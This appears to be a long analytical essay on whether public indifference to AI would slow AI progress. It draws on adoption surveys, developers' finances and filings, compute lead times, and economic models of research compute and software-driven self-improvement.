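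The Census Bureau changed its survey question in the same month as the dip, so its figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. It had been asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and an accountant who drafted emails with a chatbot might reasonably have answered no. From mid-November it asked about AI in any business function. Measured adoption nearly doubled to 18%, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, and almost all of that jump must come from the new wording.

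The later figures all use the broader question, and they rise. The share of large firms using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. Workers' reports for 2025 conflict, because Hartley and colleagues found a fall that does not appear in Bick's survey. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows the share answering yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" rising from 35.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to 37.4%, 40.7%, 43.4% and then 45.2% a year later. Any fall in the autumn of 2025 therefore seems to have been brief.

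The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in response to an executive order. The share of firms answering yes barely changed, from 24.6% in the last survey with the old term to 24.2% in the first with the new one.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that light use is what anyone should expect from a new general-purpose technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which also took decades to change how people worked. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates four stages:

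1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code.
3. Early adoption begins when individuals start using the products.
4. Adaptation follows as people and organisations change what they do to take advantage of them.

Each stage has its own speed. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people still need to learn what it is good for. Organisations then have to rearrange their work, and sometimes legislators have to change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor call this slow spread through work and institutions "diffusion". In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of air traffic control. It still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks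 of the delay are obvious.

Their best-known evidence is a survey finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. But most used it infrequently, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The economists have since raised their estimates to 45% of adults for that month and 4.1% of work hours for 2024, which is above the essay's range. Generative AI still has many users but takes up few work hours. In mid-2026, nearly 94% of work hours did not involve it.

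"Thinking" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and on hard questions they do much better than models that reply at once. The follow-up reports that almost a year after they became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between kinds of model automatically. So people hadn't bothered to look for better answers, or didn't know that a menu offered them, but they hadn't been avoiding them. OpenAI overcame something close to pure indifference by changing a default.

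*AI as Normal Technology* has many critics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that the earlier paper may be completely right about diffusion, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. It also objects that a survey of adults leaves out automated use by companies and probably misses the heaviest individual users. The point about heavy users has become stronger as agents have improved. If a programmer spends two minutes giving an agent a task that then runs all night, a survey of work hours records only those two minutes.

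Slow diffusion would not by itself delay an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society gradually "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They also doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because they think obstacles outside the systems would remain however well the systems were designed. This argument is separate from the survey evidence, and they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

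### The comparison with personal computers

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared how quickly people adopted generative AI and personal computers, counting from the first mass-market product of each. In the version of the study that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed, 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years, compared with 20% within three years for personal computers. The published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), finds that generative AI also spread faster at work, though by a smaller margin. By August 2026, according to the Harvard tracker, generative AI had reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took.

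Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this comparison because computers were expensive, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. A household had to decide that it wanted a computer before buying one in 1985, and opening ChatGPT requires much less of a decision. Rapid adoption of something free is therefore weak evidence of enthusiasm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that adoption rates ignore hours of use. Suppose a fifth of workers had a computer and spent a third of their working time on it. Computers would then take up 6.7% of work hours, slightly more than generative AI does now with about twice as many weekly users. It is unclear whether early computer users spent that much time on them, and Narayanan and Kapoor claimed only that AI's adoption might have been slower than computers' by such a measure.

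Hours of use are also a limited measure. A computer helped a typist for as long as she was typing, but a chatbot may answer in a minute a question that would have taken an hour to research, so hours of use can fall as chatbots improve. Measuring time saved avoids this problem, but it relies on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with personal computers and prefers social media, search engines and smartphones, which became widespread in years rather than decades. People also got improved features in these technologies without making a large purchase each time. But they are mostly consumer products, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow adoption concerns offices, hospitals and courts.

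The Economist noted that the spread of computers through American households slowed in the late 1980s and then surged in the 1990s, so anyone who had concluded in 1989 that the public didn't care for computers would have been badly wrong.

### Three explanations of light use

If lack of interest is the obstacle, many people who could use AI freely and profitably will still ignore it, even as models improve. If the models' limitations are the obstacle, use should be light where models perform badly and rise as they improve. If organisations are the obstacle, use should depend on the employer, and people who control their own work should use AI much more than colleagues who need permission.

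Some evidence is consistent with public indifference to AI. Bick and his co-authors asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their tasks AI regularly helped them complete. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority of workers using it. Within most occupations, some people use AI and most don't, even when their tasks are similar, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference.

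Experience explains more. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and the economists suggest that learning to use it takes effort many people haven't yet made. OpenAI similarly reports in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) that six months after signing up, users send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work. Both comparisons may overstate how much use grows with experience, since people who found AI useless have probably stopped using it. Still, if light use reflected deep-seated indifference, it should not increase with practice.

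The models' limits clearly matter in manual work. No one in the survey used AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients. For computer work, the Remote Labor Index is a better test. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

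The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Over nearly the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 25.0%, an increase of less than half. If weak models were the main obstacle and firms responded quickly to better ones, adoption should have risen far more.

This doesn't rule out the explanation, however. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after the last of those surveys, so firms had no time to react to it. An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects still fails on most of them. A manager who has to check every result may gain little until the success rate is much higher, so use could stay low for years and then jump. The index also covers whole projects, while most people ask AI for help with a small part of one.

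Slow organisations explain differences in AI use that model quality can't. Medical secretaries deal mostly with text and schedules, which suit AI well, and common measures predict that 61% of them would use it, but only 16.8% do. The economists cite privacy rules and the consequences of errors as reasons. Among special education teachers, 70.9% use AI, about twice the predicted rate, and the economists think that people with freedom in how they work often find unexpected uses for it. *Mind the Gap* likewise links adoption within and across countries to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI.

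Many firms have also barely begun using AI. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis surveyed businesses in its district, which covers Arkansas and parts of six other states. According to the bank's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, 34% said only a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly, and another 25% were still testing the tools.

This explanation doesn't easily account for senior executives, who don't need anyone's permission to use AI. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, yet they average only 1.5 hours a week. They may spend most of their time in meetings and on decisions that AI does little to help with, and they may also be more interested in having their staff use AI than in using it themselves.

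Scientists are heavy users of AI. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. The average American worker saves less than one hour a week, and the Real-Time Population Survey implies that even those who use AI every week save little more than two.

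Scientists had much the same models as everyone else, so the models were already good enough to be very useful to people with suitable work and the freedom to experiment. This suggests that, at least for desk work, slow organisations and slow learning limit AI use more than weak models do. The comparison is rough, because both surveys rely on people's own estimates and scientists who like AI may have been more likely to respond.

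Heavy use didn't remove every obstacle for them either. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the delay moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

Indifference is the weakest of the three explanations for why people use AI so little at work. It better explains why so few people sought out thinking models when they had to select one themselves, since many people want a chatbot but not necessarily the best one.

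### A small group of heavy users

AI research can advance much faster than adoption. In one year, AI's ability on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold, while the share of firms using AI rose by less than half. That progress evidently didn't require most firms to use AI.

A person who asks for one recipe a week also counts the same in these figures as an engineer who runs several agents all day. Suppose 97% of users each need one unit of computing power and the other 3% need 100 units each. The heavy users would then account for about 76% of all use. If half of the casual users lost interest, total use would fall by only 12%, compared with 38% if half of the heavy users did.

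These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Allen suggested that a few areas such as software engineering could use enough AI to justify the industry's investment, and called for more research on how much end users consume. Adoption is already highest in such work, at 87% of computer and information research scientists and 85% of information security analysts, compared with 8% of receptionists. If most demand comes from workers like these, the general public could remain lukewarm about AI for years without greatly reducing developers' sales.

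## How customer demand pays for computing power

If a small group of heavy users buys most AI services, public indifference can slow AI research only by reducing the money that reaches it. Customers pay developers, and investors use those payments to estimate how much customers will pay in future. Based on those estimates, developers and their suppliers raise capital and borrow to buy chips and build data centres. Developers then use part of the computing power for research. Other payers may make up for lost sales along the way.

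### What customers already pay for

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October as the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, and from an amendment it filed a week later. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the revenue in the same period of 2025. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in those six months. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

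Serving customers therefore took less than $3 billion of computing power, leaving more than $13 billion of revenue for everything else. That remainder is more than Anthropic's whole computing bill, so its customers are in effect paying for its research. Revenue only recently overtook computing costs, rising from less than 70 cents for every dollar spent on computing power in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

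Computing costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), so each dollar of computing brought in about $1.72. Revenue reached $16.96 billion, 12 times the figure a year earlier, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on computing power at short notice, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract, and had taken a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching donations. Companies that are short of customers don't usually pay extra to get capacity quickly, so the loss doesn't suggest weak demand.

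The press also reports much larger losses. Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of the year under standard accounting rules, but Tully explains that nearly all of this came from revaluing convertible notes, a kind of debt that investors can exchange for shares. Computing costs can't explain most of the third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion, because the operating loss, which includes those costs, was only $567 million. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, wrongly attributes the net loss largely to computing costs.

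OpenAI depends much more on investors. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. In 2025 it had spent about $2.60, going by the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises from press reports: revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The gap is narrowing in proportion to revenue but still growing in dollars, and at the third-quarter rate somebody has to provide about $44 billion a year. (The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales.)

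Both companies have grown fast. Their combined run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

This growth doesn't require many more people to take an interest in AI. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over the past year, and more than 11,900 each brought it at least $100,000. The company reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which normally means customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. If the measure covers all its customers, nearly three quarters of its current revenue comes from customers it already had a year ago.

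### Bills that fall due whether or not customers come

Demand from these customers has already led to large orders for computing power. According to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, the immediate cause of Anthropic's purchases was the very rapid growth of two products, Claude Code and Cowork. In December 2025 the company told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers before 2029. By September 2026 it had signed agreements that could cost $517 billion over a decade or so, and the amended filing gives a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure.

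That total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) gives the amount due within 12 months as $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Around $448 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by more than half to cover that average, even if Anthropic had no staff to pay. Such an increase would be easy for a company whose sales rose twelvefold in a year, but very hard if its customers lost interest.

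Anthropic warns investors about the mismatch between its revenue and its obligations. Its revenue is "primarily consumption-based", so customers pay for what they use, and much of it comes without any long-term commitment. Its obligations are much firmer. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the original filing, of which 70% by value are non-cancellable. In the larger total, AdValorem finds that about $213.8 billion is conditional or could be terminated by Anthropic, so roughly three quarters is binding.

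Binding contracts for computing power would delay any fall in research after customer demand fell. If customers left tomorrow, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its computers, and it could use the idle ones for experiments. If it had moved all its customer-serving capacity to research in the first half of 2026, its research compute would have risen by up to 50%. Indifference could therefore speed up research for about a year at a developer with enough cash. Research would suffer later, when the company had to pay for the next generation of chips.

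Shareholders might object to this use of their money, but they couldn't easily stop it. Anthropic's co-founders will jointly control one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect most of the board. The co-founders also have a business reason to protect research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to achieve self-improvement, because the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

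### Technology companies and their lenders

Developers rent most of their computing power, so the heaviest investment falls on the companies that own the data centres. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) gives their plans for capital spending in 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
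| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |

The four plans add up to about $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this money is for frontier AI, since the same companies also build warehouses and run ordinary cloud services. Anthropic's entire computing bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, its bill for a full year would be less than a fifth of Alphabet's plan.

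These companies used to fund such investment mainly from profits, but now they also borrow heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in the previous year. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) gives a broader figure of just over $4 trillion for six companies. This figure includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it measures what the companies might have to pay rather than what they expect to lose.

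The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. It also noted repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn, and suggested that the demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world.

In circular financing, suppliers help to fund their own customers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which then spends it on renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the pair has paid for anything. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and are also its largest suppliers of computing power. Broadcom, a chip designer, is providing a backstop (a promise to cover an obligation if the party that owes it can't) for a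 $63 billion chip deal.

Such arrangements can hide weak demand for a while, but someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity. The arrangements also mean that lost sales could hurt several companies at once. If a developer misses its payments, its cloud supplier loses income and may find it harder to borrow for data centres that other developers need. A modest fall in demand could therefore reduce investment by more than the value of the lost sales.

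Investors' expectations could fall faster than sales. Tully reported that Anthropic's anticipated stock market value was $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, up to nearly 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At that price, investors would be paying mostly for customers the company doesn't have yet. If they decided those customers would never come, the company could lose access to new capital while its sales were still rising.

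In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier computing power. This is persuasive for a company whose revenue is growing twelvefold a year, but it doesn't show how lenders would treat a company whose revenue had stopped growing.

### Who else could pay

A developer that lost its customers could first spend its cash reserves. Tully reports that Anthropic has $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Mowshowitz puts the money on hand at $131 billion out of $141 billion raised. Without any revenue, $122 billion would cover the company's commitments for about a year and a half. Tully expected Anthropic's share sale to raise about another $100 billion, which would extend this to a little over two years. Salaries and other costs would shorten both periods, and cancelling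 some contracts would lengthen them.

Profits from other businesses could last much longer. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and people who never use its AI still see the advertisements. It could fund a laboratory of Anthropic's present size indefinitely. It couldn't sustain the current building boom that way, which has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. Without AI customers, these companies could probably keep a large research programme going but would have little reason to keep doubling its size.

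Lenders have more money than anyone else on the list. The $305 billion of bonds would cover OpenAI's operating losses for about seven years at the third-quarter rate. But lenders expect repayment, and unless the borrower has another business, that money has to come from AI customers. Debt can fund a developer through a slump that lenders believe is temporary, but it is a poor substitute for customers if lenders think people have lost interest for good.

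Wealthy backers could fund a developer without expecting a return. Someone with $300 billion could pay for Anthropic's computing power for more than seven years at today's rate, if they could sell everything they own at its current price. If the bill kept quadrupling every year, the money would run out in less than two years. Many of the largest fortunes also consist of shares in technology companies, so they would shrink just when a developer needed them.

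Governments could pay the most if they chose to. NASA's budget peaked at about 4.4% of US federal spending in 1966, during Project Apollo. The same share of today's federal budget, which is about $7 trillion, would be roughly $300 billion a year, several times the current computing bill of any single developer. A government could also keep spending with no prospect of profit. But legislators have to keep approving the money, and NASA's share had fallen below 2% by 1970. A government is also more likely to pay for one national project than for several competing companies.

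Each of these payers could therefore sustain frontier research for at least a year or two, and some for much longer. Replacing customers as a source of growth is much harder. You estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Even a large fixed subsidy would soon cover only a small share of a bill growing this fast.

### Why growth in research compute matters

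*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates mathematically how much AI progress would slow if research compute grew more slowly, as it might if money runs short. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric that the nonprofit evaluator METR developed. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, research compute grew exponentially and the horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months.

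Let *Y* be the time horizon. *C* is now only the computing power that goes into training, and *E* is the computing power that goes into experiments. *A* is a multiplier for better algorithms: when *A* doubles, a training run achieves as much as it would have with twice the computing power. The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon depend on training compute and algorithms together, through some function *F*:

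*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

The second describes how experiments improve algorithms:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>*E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

As in the equation Ord discusses, *β* accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and *λ* determines how much progress extra input produces. The derivation has four steps.

1. Let *ε* be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when *AC* rises by 1%. The growth rate of *Y* is then *ε* times the sum of the growth rates of *C* and *A*.
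2. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>. If the top of this fraction grows faster than the bottom, algorithms improve faster and faster until the bottom catches up. The process settles when the two grow equally fast, so that *A* grows at *λ*/*β* times the rate of *E*.
3. Suppose developers divide research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. *C* and *E* then both grow at the same rate as the total, *g*.
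4. Putting these together gives

growth rate of *Y* = *ε*(1 + *λ*/*β*)*g*

The time horizon and research compute have both grown at steady rates, so *ε* must have been roughly constant. If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

AI developers need computing power both for larger training runs and for the experiments that improve algorithms. In this model, better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips for long, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

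The result is about growth in *E*. If *E* stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly. They would improve somewhat faster under a research budget fixed in dollars, because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve.

### How well the evidence supports the model

To test the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in training compute but used the same algorithms. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes. They took time horizons for Llama from a run of METR's tasks that was less careful than METR's usual ones, and also inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks. If *ε* is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

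Across the 30 points, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, over roughly four orders of magnitude of training compute. The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to about 95%. The estimated *ε* was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same.

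Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and some flattening remained. It also tests only half of the model. Comparing large and small versions of Llama shows the effect of training compute, but not whether developers with fewer chips for experiments discover better algorithms more slowly. The claim that they do rests on the assumption that computing power, rather than researchers' time, limits progress.

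They also checked what happens if progress depends on researchers' time as well as compute. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year, they calculated that halving the growth of research compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This assumes the company keeps hiring at the same rate. A developer short of money for chips would probably hire fewer people too, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

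A larger limitation is that the model excludes self-improvement driven by software alone. In Ord's equation AI systems do the research, so better AI means more research labour, which adds an extra *λ* to the exponent on *A*. Whitfill and colleagues leave this loop out and say that their forecasts hold only until such a loop begins, if it can. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether AI systems doing research could make up for a lack of chips.

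### Forecasts and an example

Whitfill and colleagues applied the result to OpenAI's spending projection from 2025, in which research compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this projection, models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. They would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the trend implies.

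The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI systems reach that standard later, so more of the progress toward it happens during the slow period. The delays grow if the flattening at the top of the line is real. In a version of the model that allows for flattening, AI systems can do one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

In August 2026, OpenAI reportedly expected to spend about $750 billion on computing power by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion. If spending triples each year, it grows by that same 13% in only about six weeks. The projected slowdown depends much more on how fast spending grows in the later years than on the total.

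Suppose AI can complete eight-hour tasks today. The length of task it can complete has to double about 4.4 times to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. At the 2019–2025 trend of one doubling every seven months, that takes about 31 months. If lost demand halves the growth of research compute, each doubling takes 14 months and the wait becomes 61 months.

Halving the growth rate is different from halving the budget. If research compute had been quadrupling each year, as the table assumes, it would still double each year at half that growth rate.

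| What happens to research compute | Time from 8-hour to 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| Quadruples every year | 31 months |
| Falls by half once, then quadruples every year | about 37 months |
| Doubles every year | 61 months |
| Grows by 41% every year | 123 months |

A developer that loses half its research compute in a single bad year is delayed by about six months, provided that growth then resumes. If the public stays lukewarm and revenue only doubles each year, the delay could be two and a half years, even though that growth would be exceptional in any other industry.

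### Faster progress in 2026

The seven-month trend no longer describes current progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's comparison doesn't cover the whole period behind the seven-month figure, so we can't simply halve that figure. As an illustration, though, if the doubling time were 3.5 months, the step from 8 hours to 167 hours would take about 15 months, or about 31 months if growth in research compute halved. The same loss of demand would then cause a delay of about 15 months instead of 30.

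Extra computing power seems unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. In the model, the pace of progress doubles only if the growth rate of research compute doubles, so a developer whose compute had been quadrupling each year would need it to grow sixteenfold a year. Anthropic's total computing bill rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.8 billion in the third. That is an annual rate of about ninefold, well above fourfold but short of sixteenfold. It also overstates the growth in computing power, because Anthropic paid a premium for much of the third-quarter capacity. New chips also take time to affect finished models.

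METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Whitfill and colleagues left out this feedback loop, which weakens their assumption that only computing power matters. The loop doesn't show that computing power has stopped mattering, since Anthropic was then buying it faster than ever. Whitfill and colleagues' model probably still gives a reasonable idea of how much a chip shortage would have slowed AI progress in 2025, but it may overstate the slowdown as AI takes over more of the work.

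### When construction sets the pace

Research compute can also slow when customers are eager. Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that larger projects take longer to build. It estimates the time from planning to use at different levels of investment:

| What a developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
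| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a year to construction time. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once to something with such uncertain returns. They pay for one stage, wait to see what customers do with the resulting models, and then decide whether to pay for the next, so longer construction delays each decision. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about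 2035.

The slowdown hasn't appeared in 2026, when spending has grown faster than 2.2-fold. Epoch AI also lists reasons it might be milder than predicted. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal, and a government could pay to speed up other projects. Investors might also learn to predict returns from benchmarks without waiting for customers. But a developer can't overcome a worldwide chip shortage by renting computing power, and grid connections, permits and local resistance also delay projects.

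Public indifference would have little immediate effect on computing power while developers want more chips than factories can make. If they want twice as many, a 20% fall in demand would still leave every factory fully booked. But lower demand could reduce investment in new factories, which would affect research several years later.

Prices help to show whether a slowdown comes from weak demand or slow construction. If customers had lost interest, chips would stand idle and the rent for computing power would fall. Slow construction would instead lead developers to pay a premium for whatever computing power they could get at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

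## Whether AI can improve itself without outside users

Customers help pay for a developer's chips, but once the developer has the chips, it may not need customers for anything else. It can use its best models in its own research before selling them, or without ever selling them. Internal use is already routine. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

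OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest AI users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices (OpenAI, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). The heaviest users reached about $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

Sales and surveys reveal little about how AI companies use their models internally, and released models show only part of the results. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump in ability and otherwise an unchanged pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

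### One round of self-improvement

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at programming and wants a better one. A round of self-improvement might run like this:

1. Researchers, or the model itself, propose changes to the way the developer trains models.
2. Copies of the model write the code for each change and test it on small models.
3. The changes that help go on to tests with larger models, where many of them fail.
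4. The developer trains a new model with the changes that survive. This can take three months or more.
5. The new model replaces the old one in the developer's own research, and the next round begins.

None of these steps requires a customer. Better software can also be used in further research almost immediately, while better chips have to be manufactured first. That is why Chan and colleagues focus on an explosion driven by software alone.

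Some rounds are much shorter or longer than this. Ord gives examples ranging from seconds, for an agent that redesigns the software around it, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. He doubts that the very short rounds would achieve much by themselves, because they leave the underlying model unchanged.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *L* for the amount of research labour. The standard equation for the production of ideas, which Chan and colleagues take from economics, is

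d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>*L*<sup>*λ*</sup>

*β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and *λ* measures how much progress extra labour produces. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour *L* is proportional to software efficiency *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>.

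Each doubling of *A* therefore has two effects. The larger workforce multiplies research output by 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2<sup>*β*</sup>. The ratio *λ*/*β* is called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* equals 1, and fades if *r* is below 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, which passes 1 at the same point.)

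Chan and colleagues work through an example with *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double training efficiency. The table compares this example with two that have lower values of *r* but the same *β* and first doubling time.

| *r* | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
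|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 3.4 months | about 16 days | about 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | about 3.4 years |
| 0.7 | 5.6 months | about 2 years | about 9 years |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better in every row. With the highest *r*, progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so improvements that would take a year at today's pace take about five weeks. With the lowest *r*, the software is still improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

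The evidence on *r* is limited. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure labour by counting the people who published papers in each area.

A *λ* of 1.40 is also doubtful, because it means that twice as many researchers produce about 2.6 times as much progress, although people working on the same problems usually duplicate some of each other's work. Computing power was growing rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* too high for a period in which computing power grows slowly, as it might if customers lost interest. Other errors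 could make *r* too low. For instance, most estimates leave out improvements to models after pretraining, and one brilliant AI researcher might achieve what a million mediocre ones can't.

### Plenty of researchers but too few experiments

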